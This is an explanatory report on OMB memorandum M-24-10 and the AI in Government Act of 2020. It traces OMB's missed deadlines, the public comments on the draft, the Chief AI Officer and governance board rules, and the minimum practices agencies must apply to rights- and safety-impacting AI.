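# OMB's late guidance on federal agencies' use of AI: the AI in Government Act and memorandum M-24-10

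## The 2020 Act, the missed deadlines and the November 2023 draft

M-24-10 is a memorandum that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a White House office, issued on March 28, 2024 to tell US federal agencies how to govern their own use of artificial intelligence. Congress had ordered this guidance in the AI in Government Act of 2020 ("the Act") with a deadline of September 2021, so OMB was two and a half years late. The memorandum also carried out part of Executive Order 14110, President Biden's AI order of October 30, 2023. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), issued under the name of OMB's director, Shalanda Young, required agencies to appoint a Chief AI Officer and to stop using AI that affects people's rights or safety unless they applied minimum safeguards. A new administration replaced the memorandum in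 April 2025.

OMB prepares the president's budget and oversees how the rest of the executive branch carries out the president's policies, partly by sending numbered memoranda to the heads of departments and agencies. The numbers follow the fiscal year, which starts in October, so M-24-10 is the tenth memorandum of fiscal 2024. Federal law has long let OMB set binding government-wide policy on information technology, as OMB explained in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), its written response to public comments on the draft. Agencies must follow M-24-10, but it creates no rights or obligations for the public, so someone wrongly denied a benefit by an agency's software could not sue on the memorandum alone.

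### What section 104 required

Representatives Pete Olson and Jerry McNerney introduced the Act in the House as H.R. 2575. According to AI Law Wiki's *AI in Government Act of 2020*, Congress folded it into the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2021, a year-end spending law, after the House passed it. It became law on December 27, 2020. Section 104 requires OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI. The Act also set up an AI Center of Excellence at the General Services Administration (GSA) and told the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) to create a job category for AI work.

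Subsection (a), as printed in the U.S. Code's *Guidance for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), gave OMB's director 270 days to send a memorandum to the head of each agency. The director had to coordinate with the White House science office and consult GSA. The memorandum had to do four things:

1. Inform agencies' policies on acquiring and using AI, and identify the responsibilities of the officials who manage it.
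2. Recommend ways to remove barriers to agencies' use of AI that still protect people's rights and liberties, as well as the country's economy and security.
3. Identify best practices for finding, assessing and reducing discriminatory effects, bias and unintended consequences, including policies for identifying the data that agencies use to train AI and the data that the AI analyzes.
4. Provide a template for the plans that agencies would have to write in response.

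The list uses mild verbs, such as "inform", "recommend", "identify" and "provide", and does not require agencies to test a system before using it or to switch one off. The obligations that section 104 places directly on agencies are in subsection (c) and concern paperwork. Within 180 days of the memorandum, each agency head must send OMB, and post on the agency's website, either a plan to achieve consistency with the memorandum or a written determination that the agency does not use AI and does not expect to.

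Subsection (b) required OMB to publish a draft of the memorandum for public comment within 180 days of enactment, with the stated aim of helping to ensure public trust. Subsection (d) required OMB to update the memorandum within two years of issuing it and every two years after that for ten years. OMB later added the two periods together and told agencies to keep filing plans until 2036.

The Act defines both "agency" and "AI" broadly. Its definition of "agency" includes the independent regulatory agencies, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which presidents often leave out of their executive orders. Its definition of "AI", taken from the 2019 defense authorization law, includes any artificial system that can learn from experience and improve when exposed to data.

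Counting from December 27, 2020, the dates work out as follows.

| Step | Period in the Act | Date on the Act's schedule | Date in fact | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft for public comment | 180 days after enactment | June 25, 2021 | November 1, 2023 | 859 days |
| Final memorandum | 270 days after enactment | September 23, 2021 | March 28, 2024 | 917 days |
| Agency plans due | 180 days after the memorandum | March 22, 2022 | September 24, 2024 | 917 days |
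| First update due | 2 years after the memorandum | September 23, 2023 | March 28, 2026 | 917 days |

The dates in the last two rows are later only because those deadlines run from the day OMB issues the memorandum. This was a weakness in the Act, because no agency plan or update to the memorandum could fall due until OMB had issued it. If OMB had kept to the schedule, the first update would have been due five weeks before the first draft appeared. Almost all of the 917-day delay came before that draft. The Act allowed 90 days between the draft and the final memorandum, and OMB took 148, which added only 58 days.

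### Two documents that did not fill the gap

Agencies did have some instructions on AI in these years, and it is easy to mistake them for the missing guidance.

M-21-06, an OMB memorandum of November 17, 2020, can be confused with the guidance the Act required. It came out more than a month before the Act became law, under Executive Order 13859 of February 2019, and it concerned the regulation of AI outside government. It set out ten principles for agencies to weigh when deciding whether and how to regulate companies' AI, and it urged them not to hamper innovation needlessly. It offered little help to an agency that wanted to buy a fraud-detection system or check one for bias. The confusion arises because M-21-06 also told agencies to publish plans to "achieve consistency" with it. A table in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability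 Office (GAO), mistakenly describes the plans that the Act requires as plans for consistency with "the memorandum on regulation".

Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed on December 3, 2020, dealt with agencies' own use of AI. It set nine principles, including that AI should be lawful, accurate, secure, understandable and regularly monitored. It told agencies to name a responsible official, compile and publish an inventory of their AI uses, and fix or retire any system that broke the principles. It also told OMB to post a public roadmap of the policy guidance it planned to write. But the order exempted the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and the independent regulators. Its principles were also general, and putting them into practice depended on guidance that OMB had not yet written.

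The inventories show how far agencies got with the principles alone. GAO examined 23 of the 24 large agencies listed in the Chief Financial Officers Act (the CFO Act agencies), all but Defense. For fiscal year 2022, 20 of them reported 1,241 uses of AI, of which about 200 were in operation. Fifteen of the 20 inventories had gaps or errors. The State Department, for example, later removed 15 entries because they were not AI. Customs and Border Protection has a public website about its facial recognition service for travelers, but its parent department's inventory omitted the system.

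### The evidence of delay

That last example comes from the most systematic study of the period, which Stanford's AI institute first released on December 20, 2022, as a white paper, *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*. The conference version, *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023), examined the Act together with Executive Orders 13859 and 13960. Lawrence, Cui and Ho went through the three texts line by line, listed every action required of a federal body, and sorted the actions by whether they had a deadline, had none, or were continuing duties. In October and November 2022 they searched public sources for proof that each action had happened, giving the agency the benefit of the doubt where a requirement was vague.

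They could verify fewer than 40 percent of 45 requirements as implemented. The paper's detailed counts do not quite add up, so this report gives its summary figure. The Act did worst on deadlines, as none of its four requirements with a due date had been met. Two belonged to OPM and concerned the AI workforce. The other two were OMB's memorandum and the agency plans that were to follow it.

The paper puts OMB's deadline in October 2021, but the 270 days from enactment ended on September 23. Counting the agency plans as a separate failure is also harsh, since agencies could not write plans for consistency with a memorandum that did not exist. Half of the Act's missed deadlines therefore result from OMB's failure to issue the memorandum on time. The paper acknowledges that a search of public sources can miss work that agencies keep internal. This matters for many of the 45 items but hardly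 at all for this one, because the Act required OMB to publish a draft, which would have been hard to miss.

In late 2022, as the Act's second anniversary approached, Senator Rob Portman wrote to Young to ask for an update. He was the senior Republican on the Senate committee that oversees government operations. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reported that he complained about the missing guidance and the missing template for agency plans. Agencies were already running AI systems, he wrote, and without the guidance "the value of those systems remain in doubt".

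GAO published its report on December 12, 2023, after a 20-month audit. It rated the memorandum required by the Act "not implemented", although the draft was already public. OMB had told the auditors that it was working on the Act's requirements but gave no time frame. GAO recommended that OMB issue the guidance. OMB agreed and said the draft would meet the recommendation once it was final.

GAO also examined how the missing guidance had affected agencies. Some had gone ahead without it. NASA, for example, published a framework for ethical AI in April 2021 and was drafting its own policy and handbook. Others waited, including GSA, which told GAO that it would write its overdue plan for complying with Executive Order 13960 only after an expected new order and OMB memorandum had come out. The delay therefore also held up work on a separate requirement. GAO warned that without the guidance agencies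 would probably develop inconsistent policies. This forecast is plausible but goes beyond the documented harm, which is that agencies had no basis for the plans the Act required.

GAO's report records no reason from OMB for the delay, only that work was in progress. Lawrence and colleagues, writing from outside OMB, inferred "a resource shortage, a leadership vacuum, and a capacity gap" across the government, which vague instructions made worse. They drew on earlier research, including an analysis of 22,000 regulations under review at OMB's regulatory office, which found that vacant leadership posts, thin staffing and heavy workloads held back the president's priority rules. They did not rule out other explanations, such as that agencies may put less effort into tasks far from their core work, or into orders that a departing president signs and a successor may drop. The second explanation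 fits Executive Order 13960 better than it fits the Act, which no president could revoke.

The diagnosis is reasonable for the government as a whole but weaker for this memorandum. An office can miss deadlines because it lacks staff or because it gives the work low priority, and the missed deadlines alone don't show which. The later timing gives some support to low priority as the explanation. In May 2023 the White House announced that OMB would release draft guidance that summer, but OMB missed that date. It then published the draft two days after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order gave OMB 150 days to issue the guidance, and OMB issued it on March 28, 2024, the 150th day. Industrial Cyber's *White House issues policy on AI risk mitigation and benefits* reported that agencies had by then confirmed completing all of the order's 150-day actions. So OMB could meet a deadline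 that the president had set and the White House was tracking. Its staff had evidently been working on the guidance for months before the order, though, so the job took longer than 150 days.

### What a second statute and Executive Order 14110 added

By the time OMB published its draft, the Act was only one of three legal bases for it.

The second was the Advancing American AI Act, which Congress passed in December 2022 as part of the annual defense authorization law. It made the inventories of Executive Order 13960 a statutory duty, so a later president could not simply cancel them. The Defense Department is exempt from the inventory duty, and intelligence agencies are exempt from all of the law's requirements. The law also required OMB to develop an "initial means" of dealing with a range of concerns about agencies' AI, including any that the director judged relevant to appropriate use and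 to the protection of privacy and government data. This open-ended wording helped OMB defend its authority to issue binding rules. Section 104 of the 2020 Act refers to recommendations and best practices, and when one commenter doubted that OMB could order agencies to stop using AI that broke its rules, OMB cited the 2022 law alongside the 2020 Act and its older authority over information technology.

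The third basis was section 10.1 of Executive Order 14110. Federal Budget IQ's *OMB Imposes Comprehensive AI Use, Procurement, and Risk Management Requirements* quotes its central instruction, which was for OMB's director to issue guidance "to strengthen the effective and appropriate use of AI", advance innovation and manage risks. The order was much more specific than the Act about who should do the work. The Act asked OMB to identify the responsibilities of whichever officials managed AI, whereas the order created the post of Chief AI Officer, which replaced the responsible official of Executive Order 13960, and provided for a council to coordinate the agencies' work. The order also excluded from this guidance AI that forms part of a national security system, which a separate presidential memorandum was to cover.

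The three sources do not all cover the same agencies. Executive Order 14110, like Executive Order 13960 before it, excluded the independent regulators. The two statutes include them, and OMB's memorandum applied to them too because it was based on the statutes as well as the order.

### The draft and the comment period

OMB released the draft, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2023), on November 1, 2023. The draft proposed rules under three headings.

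Under the draft, each agency would name a Chief AI Officer within 60 days of the final memorandum, and each CFO Act agency would set up a board of senior officials to meet at least quarterly. Agencies would file the compliance plans that the Act required. From 2024 they would have to include more in their inventories about uses affecting rights or safety, including the risks, how the agency was managing them, and any exemptions it had granted itself. The Defense Department would send OMB aggregate figures instead of an inventory.

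Under the draft's innovation provisions, CFO Act agencies would write an AI strategy. The draft also gave all agencies recommendations on obstacles such as poor data, outdated infrastructure, cybersecurity rules and a shortage of skilled staff, and it addressed generative AI separately.

The draft's most important proposal, under the heading on risk, was a set of minimum practices for AI that affects rights or safety. The draft also listed uses of AI that agencies would have to presume affect one or the other.

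Section 104 required the memorandum to cover four items, and the draft did more than Congress asked on some and less on one. It covered officials' responsibilities in detail and made recommendations on barriers. Congress had asked OMB to identify best practices on discrimination and unintended consequences, and the draft made many of them compulsory. But the Act also required the memorandum itself to include a template for agency plans, and the draft said only that OMB would provide templates. The final version, M-24-10, used nearly the same words, so OMB issued it without the required template.

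The formal notice, OMB's *Request for Comments on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2023), appeared in the Federal Register on November 3 with eight questions for the public. Among other things, OMB asked whether the Chief AI Officer's role was flexible enough for agencies of very different sizes, and whether agencies should create new governance bodies or extend existing ones. It also asked which uses belonged on the lists of presumed risks, whether the minimum practices set the right baseline, and what the public should be able to see in the inventories.

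OMB accepted comments on the draft from November 2 to December 5, 2023, just under five weeks. It had allowed two months for the draft of M-21-06 in 2020. The Act sets no minimum comment period. A few commenters asked for more time, but OMB refused, saying the submissions were already numerous, varied and detailed. It received 208 of them. A week after the comment period closed, GAO published its finding that the guidance was still missing. OMB issued the final memorandum 114 days after the close of comments.

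## Who must govern AI in each agency under M-24-10

OMB kept the draft's basic design in the final memorandum. The head of each agency remains responsible for its AI, a Chief AI Officer does most of the work, and at the large agencies a board of senior officials oversees that work. OMB changed many details after reading the comments, and several of the changes gave agencies more flexibility.

### Which agencies and which AI

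M-24-10 takes its definition of "agency" from the Act, which borrows it from an older law on federal information policy. The definition includes the executive and military departments, government corporations, the Executive Office of the President and the independent regulatory agencies. Young explains in a footnote that it excludes GAO, the Federal Election Commission, the governments of the District of Columbia and the territories, and government-owned facilities run by contractors, including defense laboratories.

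Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), does not cover the independent regulators. M-24-10 applies to them because of the AI in Government Act. Under the order alone, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would not have had to name a Chief AI Officer or publish a plan.

OMB also took its definition of AI from the Act. One commenter complained that this definition was narrower than the one in Executive Order 14110 and inconsistent with it. The order defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. OMB replied that it had used the Act's definition because the Act had ordered the guidance. The memorandum explains that a system can count as AI however simple it is and whether or not a person oversees it, but that software that only follows rules written by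 people does not count. OMB also refused to add "automated decision-making systems" to the definition, since some of them use no AI. A benefits calculator that only follows hand-written rules is therefore outside the memorandum, even if it wrongly denies someone a payment.

Within these limits, the memorandum applies to new and existing AI that an agency develops, buys or uses, and to AI that others run on its behalf. It does not govern how agencies regulate private companies' AI, which was the subject of M-21-06. The draft already had that exclusion, and the final version added three more:

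- An agency may examine a company's AI as a possible target of enforcement without applying the memorandum to it. If the agency uses the same tool to investigate someone else, the rules apply.
- Agencies may develop tests and standards for general use.
- Agencies may use AI in basic or applied research, unless the research aims to develop a particular AI application for the agency.

Commenters objected more strongly to the exclusion of AI that is part of a national security system, the legal term for computer systems used for intelligence, military command, weapons and similar work. They feared that an agency could cite a trivial security purpose to shield AI used for policing or immigration. Some asked OMB to cover systems with both security and civilian functions. OMB answered that Executive Order 14110 required the exclusion and that federal law limits which systems qualify. The order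 does require it, but section 104 of the Act contains no such exclusion. OMB offered no separate rule for systems with both functions.

The risk rules also don't cover state and local governments that run federally funded programs. Some commenters wanted them to, but OMB declined because the Act and the order concern agencies' own use of AI. It only encouraged agencies to consider the minimum practices when they set criteria for awarding funds.

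### The Chief AI Officer

Every agency head had 60 days, until May 27, 2024, to name a Chief AI Officer. An agency that already had one was supposed to check whether that person needed more authority. Agencies must also tell OMB within 30 days if the officer changes or the post becomes vacant.

The memorandum lists 21 duties for the officer, five more than the draft, in three groups. The first and longest group concerns coordination. The officer advises the agency's leaders on AI, keeps the inventory, writes the compliance plan and the AI strategy, and works with the finance and personnel chiefs on money and staff. The officer also represents the agency on the interagency council that Executive Order 14110 created. According to the White House, this council had met regularly since December 2023. Many agencies therefore had an officer before the memorandum came out.

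The second group is about promoting AI. The officer finds good uses for it, removes obstacles and advocates for its benefits within the agency and to the public. The third group is about risk. The officer runs the agency's risk program, assesses individual systems where necessary, and sets up controls to keep the agency from using AI that breaks the rules. One such control is the security approval a federal system needs before it can operate. The officer can also waive safeguards for a particular use. The same person therefore promotes AI, polices it and grants exceptions, which could be awkward when a system the officer has championed turns out to break the rules.

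At CFO Act agencies, the Chief AI Officer must belong to the Senior Executive Service or hold an equivalent rank. At other agencies, the officer must be at least a GS-15, the top grade of the main civil service pay scale. The officer must also be senior enough to deal regularly with the deputy secretary.

An agency may give the role to an existing official who has "significant expertise in AI". Commenters disputed both parts of this rule. On expertise, some wanted law enforcement agencies to choose people who knew civil rights, digital safety and ethics, and others asked OMB to list specific degrees and technical experience. OMB refused to add these requirements, saying that agencies differ too much in size, mission and budget.

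Commenters accepted letting the chief AI officer hold two posts as a stopgap, but wanted agencies to move to AI offices whose leaders worked mainly on AI. OMB instead loosened its requirement. Young's draft had required AI to be the officer's "primary role" at CFO Act agencies. The final version requires only that it be "a primary role", and adds the chief information officer to the examples of officials who could take the job. In its published reply, OMB repeats the argument about differences between agencies but does not explain the change of wording.

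Later evidence suggests that both sides had a point. Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, found that 71 of the 80 officers whom agencies had publicly named by October 2024 also held another post. Some of the Chief AI Officers they interviewed anonymously defended the arrangement as practical, given the tight deadlines and small budgets, and thought a small agency might not have enough work for a full-time officer. Officers at larger agencies saw more value in a dedicated post, because the volume of AI work and the inquiries from Congress, oversight bodies and the press could strain someone with another job. One interviewee thought the officers' council had too little real knowledge of AI, which supports the commenters who wanted stricter qualifications, though it is only one person's impression.

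### The AI Governance Board

Each CFO Act agency also had until May 27, 2024 to convene an AI Governance Board. The deputy secretary chairs the board and the Chief AI Officer is vice-chair. The agency should not give these roles to anyone else. The full board, including the deputy secretary, must meet at least twice a year. The draft had proposed meeting twice as often.

The rest of the board must include senior officials responsible for:

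- information technology, cybersecurity, data, statistics and privacy
- civil rights and civil liberties, equity, and legal matters
- personnel, procurement, budget and agency management
- customer experience, program evaluation, and the programs that actually use AI

Agencies should also consider including someone from the inspector general's office on their boards, and the memorandum encourages boards to consult outside experts. An agency may use an existing body, such as its data governance board, if it meets the rules on leadership and membership. The Departments of Defense, Veterans Affairs, Housing and Urban Development, and State already had boards when the memorandum came out. Smaller agencies don't need a board but must still coordinate the officials involved.

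The memorandum describes the board's membership in much more detail than its decisions. The board has a general duty to govern the agency's use of AI, including removing barriers and managing risks, but the memorandum reserves no specific decision for it. The Chief AI Officer holds the power to waive a safeguard and may not delegate it. The board may be useful mainly because it makes the deputy secretary, usually an agency's second-highest official, spend some time on AI.

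### What agencies must publish

The table shows the duties in this part of the memorandum and when they fell due.

| Duty | Agencies | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Name a Chief AI Officer | All | May 27, 2024 |
| Convene an AI Governance Board | CFO Act agencies | May 27, 2024 |
| Publish a compliance plan, or a statement that the agency does not use AI and does not expect to | All | September 24, 2024, then every two years until 2036 |
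| Publish an AI strategy | CFO Act agencies | March 28, 2025 |
| Publish an inventory of AI uses | All except Defense and intelligence agencies | Every year |
| Publish total figures for uses left out of the inventory | All except intelligence agencies | Every year |
| Share AI code, models and data | All except intelligence agencies | Ongoing |

A compliance plan describes how the agency will meet the memorandum's requirements, including how it will update its own AI principles. FedScoop reported that the first plans also covered how agencies would collect information for their inventories, remove barriers to AI and decide which uses affect rights or safety. Wang and colleagues point out that OMB did not specify whether a bureau inside a department needed its own plan. Some commenters wanted each plan to name the official responsible for every part of it. OMB refused, arguing that a fixed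 list would soon be out of date and that the Chief AI Officer was already responsible for the plan. The Act requires publication, so OMB could not agree to other commenters' request to keep the plans secret in case they helped attackers.

The inventories are more detailed and list individual uses. From 2024, agencies had to identify which uses affect rights or safety and explain how they were managing the risks. MeriTalk reported that, in its instructions, OMB asked agencies whether they had a process for testing and monitoring the AI in those uses, whether they had consulted affected groups, and what they were doing about discrimination. The memorandum also went further than the draft on uses left out of the inventories. It requires other agencies, as well as the Defense Department, to report total figures for these uses and to publish them.

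The statutory duty to keep inventories lasts for less time than the duty to file plans. The Advancing American AI Act, as printed in the U.S. Code's *Responsibility of Director*, directs OMB to require inventories for five years, so that duty ends around the start of 2028.

Each CFO Act agency's strategy must set out its most important current and planned uses of AI, although the Defense Department may omit these. The agency must also assess its "AI maturity", meaning its capacity to adopt AI successfully and responsibly, and set goals for improving it. The strategy must also cover computing infrastructure, research, staffing and priorities for future spending. A few commenters thought this language pushed agencies to adopt AI for its own sake. OMB kept it and pointed to other passages directing agencies to judge from evidence whether AI suits a task.

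### Sharing code and models

OMB added the duty to share code to the final version after commenters asked for more openness. Agencies must share code that they developed or paid someone to develop for AI in active use, including models and their weights (the numerical values a model learns in training). They must also release it publicly as open source software. For data, agencies must publish what an existing open-data law requires.

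An agency may withhold code if a law or contract prevents its release. It may also withhold code if release would create an identifiable risk to national security, confidentiality, privacy, or people's rights or safety, or to the agency's own mission, programs, operations, systems or staff. An agency that can't release everything should still share what it can, such as the data it used to evaluate a model.

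The exception for contracts is a weak point because the memorandum only encourages agencies to negotiate contracts that allow sharing. An agency that signs a restrictive contract has no duty to release the code. The exception for risks to the agency's operations is also broad, although the word "identifiable" requires an agency to have a particular risk in mind.

### How the memorandum matches section 104

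Congress had already adjusted OMB's assignment once, in the Advancing American AI Act, which directed OMB to consider the principles of Executive Order 13960, recommendations from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and input from privacy and civil rights experts, academics and industry.

Of the four things section 104 required, the memorandum is strongest on officials' responsibilities. It is weaker on acquisition, which the Act put in the same clause. It gives agencies recommendations, such as securing enough rights to their data to avoid dependence on one vendor and stopping vendors from training commercial products on government data without permission. Commenters asked for standard contract clauses, but OMB left contracts to a separate memorandum, M-24-18, issued later in 2024.

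In response to the Act's request for recommendations on barriers, OMB advised agencies to provide suitable computing power and software, improve their data, adapt their security approvals to AI, and find safe ways to use generative AI. The memorandum also recommends that each agency appoint someone to track the hiring of AI specialists. Like the draft, the final version requires safeguards against discrimination and unintended consequences.

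The one clear omission is the template for agency plans, which OMB promised in the memorandum but gave to agencies separately. Wang and colleagues had to reconstruct its contents from wording that several agencies had copied into their plans. The omission probably did agencies little practical harm, since they still received a template, but the public lost the chance to comment on it.

### Could OMB order agencies to stop?

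The commenter who doubted OMB's power to make agencies stop using AI had some basis, since neither AI statute mentions switching a system off. The open-ended wording that OMB cited from the 2022 law comes from a subsection that is mainly about government contracts and expires in December 2027. OMB's older authority over information technology is a firmer basis for that power because it does not depend on either statute.

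The question made little difference for the executive departments while Executive Order 14110 was in force, because the president himself had called for required safeguards. It mattered more for the independent regulators, because OMB's power to make them stop using a system rested entirely on statutes. OMB also prepared for a court challenge by including a footnote in M-24-10 stating that if a judge blocks one provision, the others should remain in effect.

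Other commenters thought OMB was too lenient and wanted it to make its approval of agencies' budgets depend on compliance and to require proof that agencies were spending dedicated funds on managing AI risks. OMB replied that it had several ways to oversee agencies and saw no need to commit in advance to these penalties, which neither the statutes nor the executive orders specified. The memorandum directs agency heads to find the necessary resources or request them through the budget process, but it provides no funding and sets no penalty for missing a deadline. OMB could still consider compliance when it reviewed an agency's budget request, but it did not tell agencies in advance what the consequences of noncompliance would be.

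## The minimum practices for AI that affects rights or safety

M-24-10 required agencies to apply a set of minimum practices to every use of rights-impacting or safety-impacting AI by December 1, 2024, or stop that use until it complied. An agency could be exempted by an extension from OMB or a waiver from its own Chief AI Officer. The rules don't bind intelligence agencies, although OMB encourages them to follow the practices.

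The draft set the deadline at August 1. Many commenters called this too soon and noted that OMB's separate guidance on buying AI was not due until September. OMB added four months, giving agencies eight months from the memorandum's release.

### The two definitions

Rights-impacting AI is AI whose output serves as "a principal basis for a decision or action" about a specific person or entity. The decision must have a "legal, material, binding, or similarly significant effect" on one of the following:

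- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- equal opportunities, including fair access to education, housing, insurance, credit and employment
- access to critical government resources or services, or the ability to apply for them

AI is safety-impacting if it triggers an action, or provides a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of people, the environment, critical infrastructure, or strategic assets such as classified information. The definition does not require a decision about a particular person, and it covers AI that acts directly, such as software that opens a valve at a water plant.

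Both definitions depend on the phrase "principal basis", which the memorandum does not define. OMB's *AI in Government Memo draft for public review* (November 2023) required only that the output serve as "a basis" for a decision affecting someone's rights. Some commenters thought this would cover harmless uses. Stanford RegLab (2023), a university group that works with agencies on data science, warned that it could cover campsite permits and the digit recognition that the Postal Service uses to sort mail. RegLab proposed "the principal basis". OMB chose "a principal basis", which seems to allow a decision to have more than one principal basis.

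*OMB Finalizes Long Awaited Guidance on Federal AI Use*, from the privacy group EPIC, called instead for the rules to reach beyond AI that is the principal basis for a decision. There is good reason to worry about the narrower test, because people tend to defer to automated suggestions, a habit known as automation bias. A score that is officially one input among several can therefore end up determining the decision.

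### The lists of presumed uses

Agencies must check every current or planned use of AI against the definitions. To help them, OMB listed purposes in Appendix I that agencies must presume to affect safety or rights. Each category has 14 purposes, up from 11 in the draft.

The safety list includes controlling dams, electrical grids and nuclear reactors, moving vehicles, detecting weapons, and deciding to summon first responders. The rights list includes facial recognition and license plate readers in law enforcement, risk assessments in asylum cases, detecting emotions or deception, screening tenants, hiring, credit scoring, and decisions on eligibility for critical government services. Both lists include medical diagnosis. OMB added gunshot detection and copying a person's voice without consent, among other uses, and removed responses to insider threats.

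The lists use a broader test than the definitions. The presumption applies when an agency uses AI to "control or significantly influence" the outcome of a listed activity, and AI can significantly influence a decision without being a principal basis for it. The rights list also includes crime forecasting, though a forecast for a neighborhood may not lead to a decision about a specific person, which the definition requires.

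A Chief AI Officer can remove a listed use from the rules by determining in writing that it does not meet either definition. The officer must base the determination on a documented risk assessment of that system in its context, may not delegate it, and must report it to OMB within 30 days with supporting evidence. The agency must certify each year that its determinations remain valid. It must also publish a summary and justification of each one, as far as law and policy allow. These duties apply only to listed uses, so an agency that decides an unlisted use falls outside the definitions does not have to publish its reasons.

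Critics disagreed about how officers would use this power. RegLab expected too few determinations, because an official who exempts a system risks blame if it goes wrong. Amos Toh told Federal News Network that the criteria were highly subjective and gave agencies a way to exempt themselves. Both predictions are plausible, and an agency's attitude to AI probably matters more than the wording of the criteria.

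Other commenters asked for an exhaustive list of covered uses. OMB replied that no list could cover everything the government does, and that the risk of a use depends on its context. Some wanted several tiers of risk, as in the European Union's AI Act, which puts heavier duties on riskier uses. OMB called its own approach "more streamlined". It is simpler, but an agency must apply the same practices to every rights-impacting use, whether the stakes are a small grant or someone's detention, though it can vary how much work it puts into each practice.

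### Nine practices for both categories

Agencies must complete the first three practices before they use the AI. For AI already in use, they had to complete them by the deadline. They must continue the other six for as long as they use the AI.

1. Write an impact assessment. It must cover the AI's purpose and expected benefit, its risks and possible failures, the people it will affect most, and the quality and origin of its data.
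2. Test the AI in conditions as close as possible to real use.
3. Have an office that took no part in developing the system review the assessment and the test results.
4. Monitor the AI for declining performance and for changes in its effect on rights or safety.
5. Review the risks at least once a year and after any significant modification. People must carry out this review, and it must include a new real-world test.
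6. Reduce any new risks, for example by updating the AI or requiring more human intervention.
7. Train the AI's operators to interpret its output and to resist automation bias.
8. Identify decisions that the AI may not make without additional human oversight. Where nobody could step in quickly enough, the system needs a fail-safe.
9. Describe the AI in plain language in the public inventory, and tell people when they use a service that relies on it and is likely to affect them.

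Commenters objected to the data requirement in the impact assessment, arguing that nobody could fully document hundreds of gigabytes of training data and that disclosure could expose vendors' trade secrets. They suggested summaries, or a rule limited to data that the agency itself adds.

OMB replied that an agency that can't get the data after a reasonable effort needs only "sufficient descriptive information" from the vendor. This was hardly a concession, since the draft already contained that phrase, and the final version requires more in some respects, including how the vendor collected and prepared the data. OMB kept vendors' data within the rule because flawed training data affects how a system performs. Testing is easier to reconcile with trade secrets because an agency without access to a model can submit queries and study the answers.

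### Six more practices for rights-impacting AI

Before using rights-impacting AI, an agency must record any use of data about legally protected characteristics, such as race or age. It should also check whether other data could stand in for them, as a home address can for race. The agency must test whether the AI performs significantly worse for some groups, and mitigate disparities that lead to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, or that decrease equity.

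This test can require demographic data that agencies don't have. According to RegLab, 21 of the 25 agencies that filed equity plans reported serious data problems. Some commenters wanted OMB to make collection easier, while others feared that agencies would gather sensitive data and use it for other purposes. OMB said it had adjusted the final text to focus on data to which agencies have "ready access". This avoids a new collection program, but an agency with no data on race may not discover a racial disparity.

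The second practice is to consult affected communities and seek public feedback where appropriate. The draft required consultation only "to the extent practicable". OMB removed that phrase, as the research group Data & Society had wanted. The draft also told agencies to consider dropping the AI if feedback was negative. RegLab objected that any large group will include some critics. Under the final version, an agency should not use the AI if, after assessing the feedback, it concludes that doing so would cause more harm than good.

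The other four practices continue while the AI is in use:

- The agency must monitor the AI for discrimination that emerges after deployment.
- It must notify people when use of the AI results in an adverse decision about them, and tell them how to contact the agency and about any right to appeal.
- Where practicable, it must give people who contest the AI's effects a timely human review and a possible remedy. Existing appeals processes can serve this purpose.
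- Where practicable, it must let people opt out of the AI in favor of a human alternative.

As an example of the opt-out, the White House said that travelers can decline facial recognition at airports without losing their place in line. Unlike the draft, the final memorandum exempts agencies from offering an opt-out for AI that they use solely to prevent, detect or investigate fraud or cybersecurity incidents, or to conduct a criminal investigation.

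### When an agency must stop

M-24-10 gives agencies other reasons to stop using a system besides missing the December deadline. It uses "must" for some reasons and the weaker "should" for others.

| Situation | Instruction |
|---|---|
| The AI does not comply by December 1, 2024 and has no extension or waiver | Must stop until it complies |
| The expected benefits do not meaningfully outweigh the risks | Should not use it |
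| Tests do not show that the AI will deliver its benefits with its risks sufficiently reduced | Should not use it |
| Risks exceed an acceptable level and the agency cannot reduce them enough | Must stop as soon as practicable |
| The agency cannot adequately mitigate a risk of unlawful discrimination | Must stop using it for decisions, consistent with the law |
| Monitoring reveals discrimination that the agency cannot sufficiently mitigate | Must safely discontinue it |

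Some commenters asked OMB to ban certain uses outright, such as predictive policing and emotion recognition. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Priorities for Office of Management & Budget Memorandum on Advancing Governance, Innovation* (2024), a summary of requests from nine civil society groups, also lists social scoring and one-to-many facial recognition, which compares one face with many stored ones. OMB refused, replying that the memorandum directs agencies not to use AI whose benefits do not meaningfully outweigh its risks, and that a ban would rule out beneficial uses. But that instruction uses the word "should", and each agency weighs the benefits and risks itself. An agency that thinks emotion recognition is worthwhile may use it after completing the minimum practices.

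### Exclusions, extensions and waivers

Under two narrow exclusions, an agency does not have to follow the practices when it uses AI only to evaluate a product it might buy, or only to bring a system into compliance, as in a controlled test.

An agency could ask OMB for an extension of up to one year for a particular use of AI that could not feasibly comply by the deadline. It had to apply before October 15, 2024, justify the delay, describe how it was limiting the risks in the meantime and present a plan for full compliance. OMB would not renew extensions. The draft memorandum had not limited them to one year.

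A Chief AI Officer may waive one or more practices for a particular system if a written risk assessment finds that following them would leave people's safety or rights in greater danger overall, or would pose "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". For the opt-out alone, the officer may also cite undue hardship to the agency or show that a human alternative would be less fair. As with determinations, the officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must certify it annually and publish a summary.

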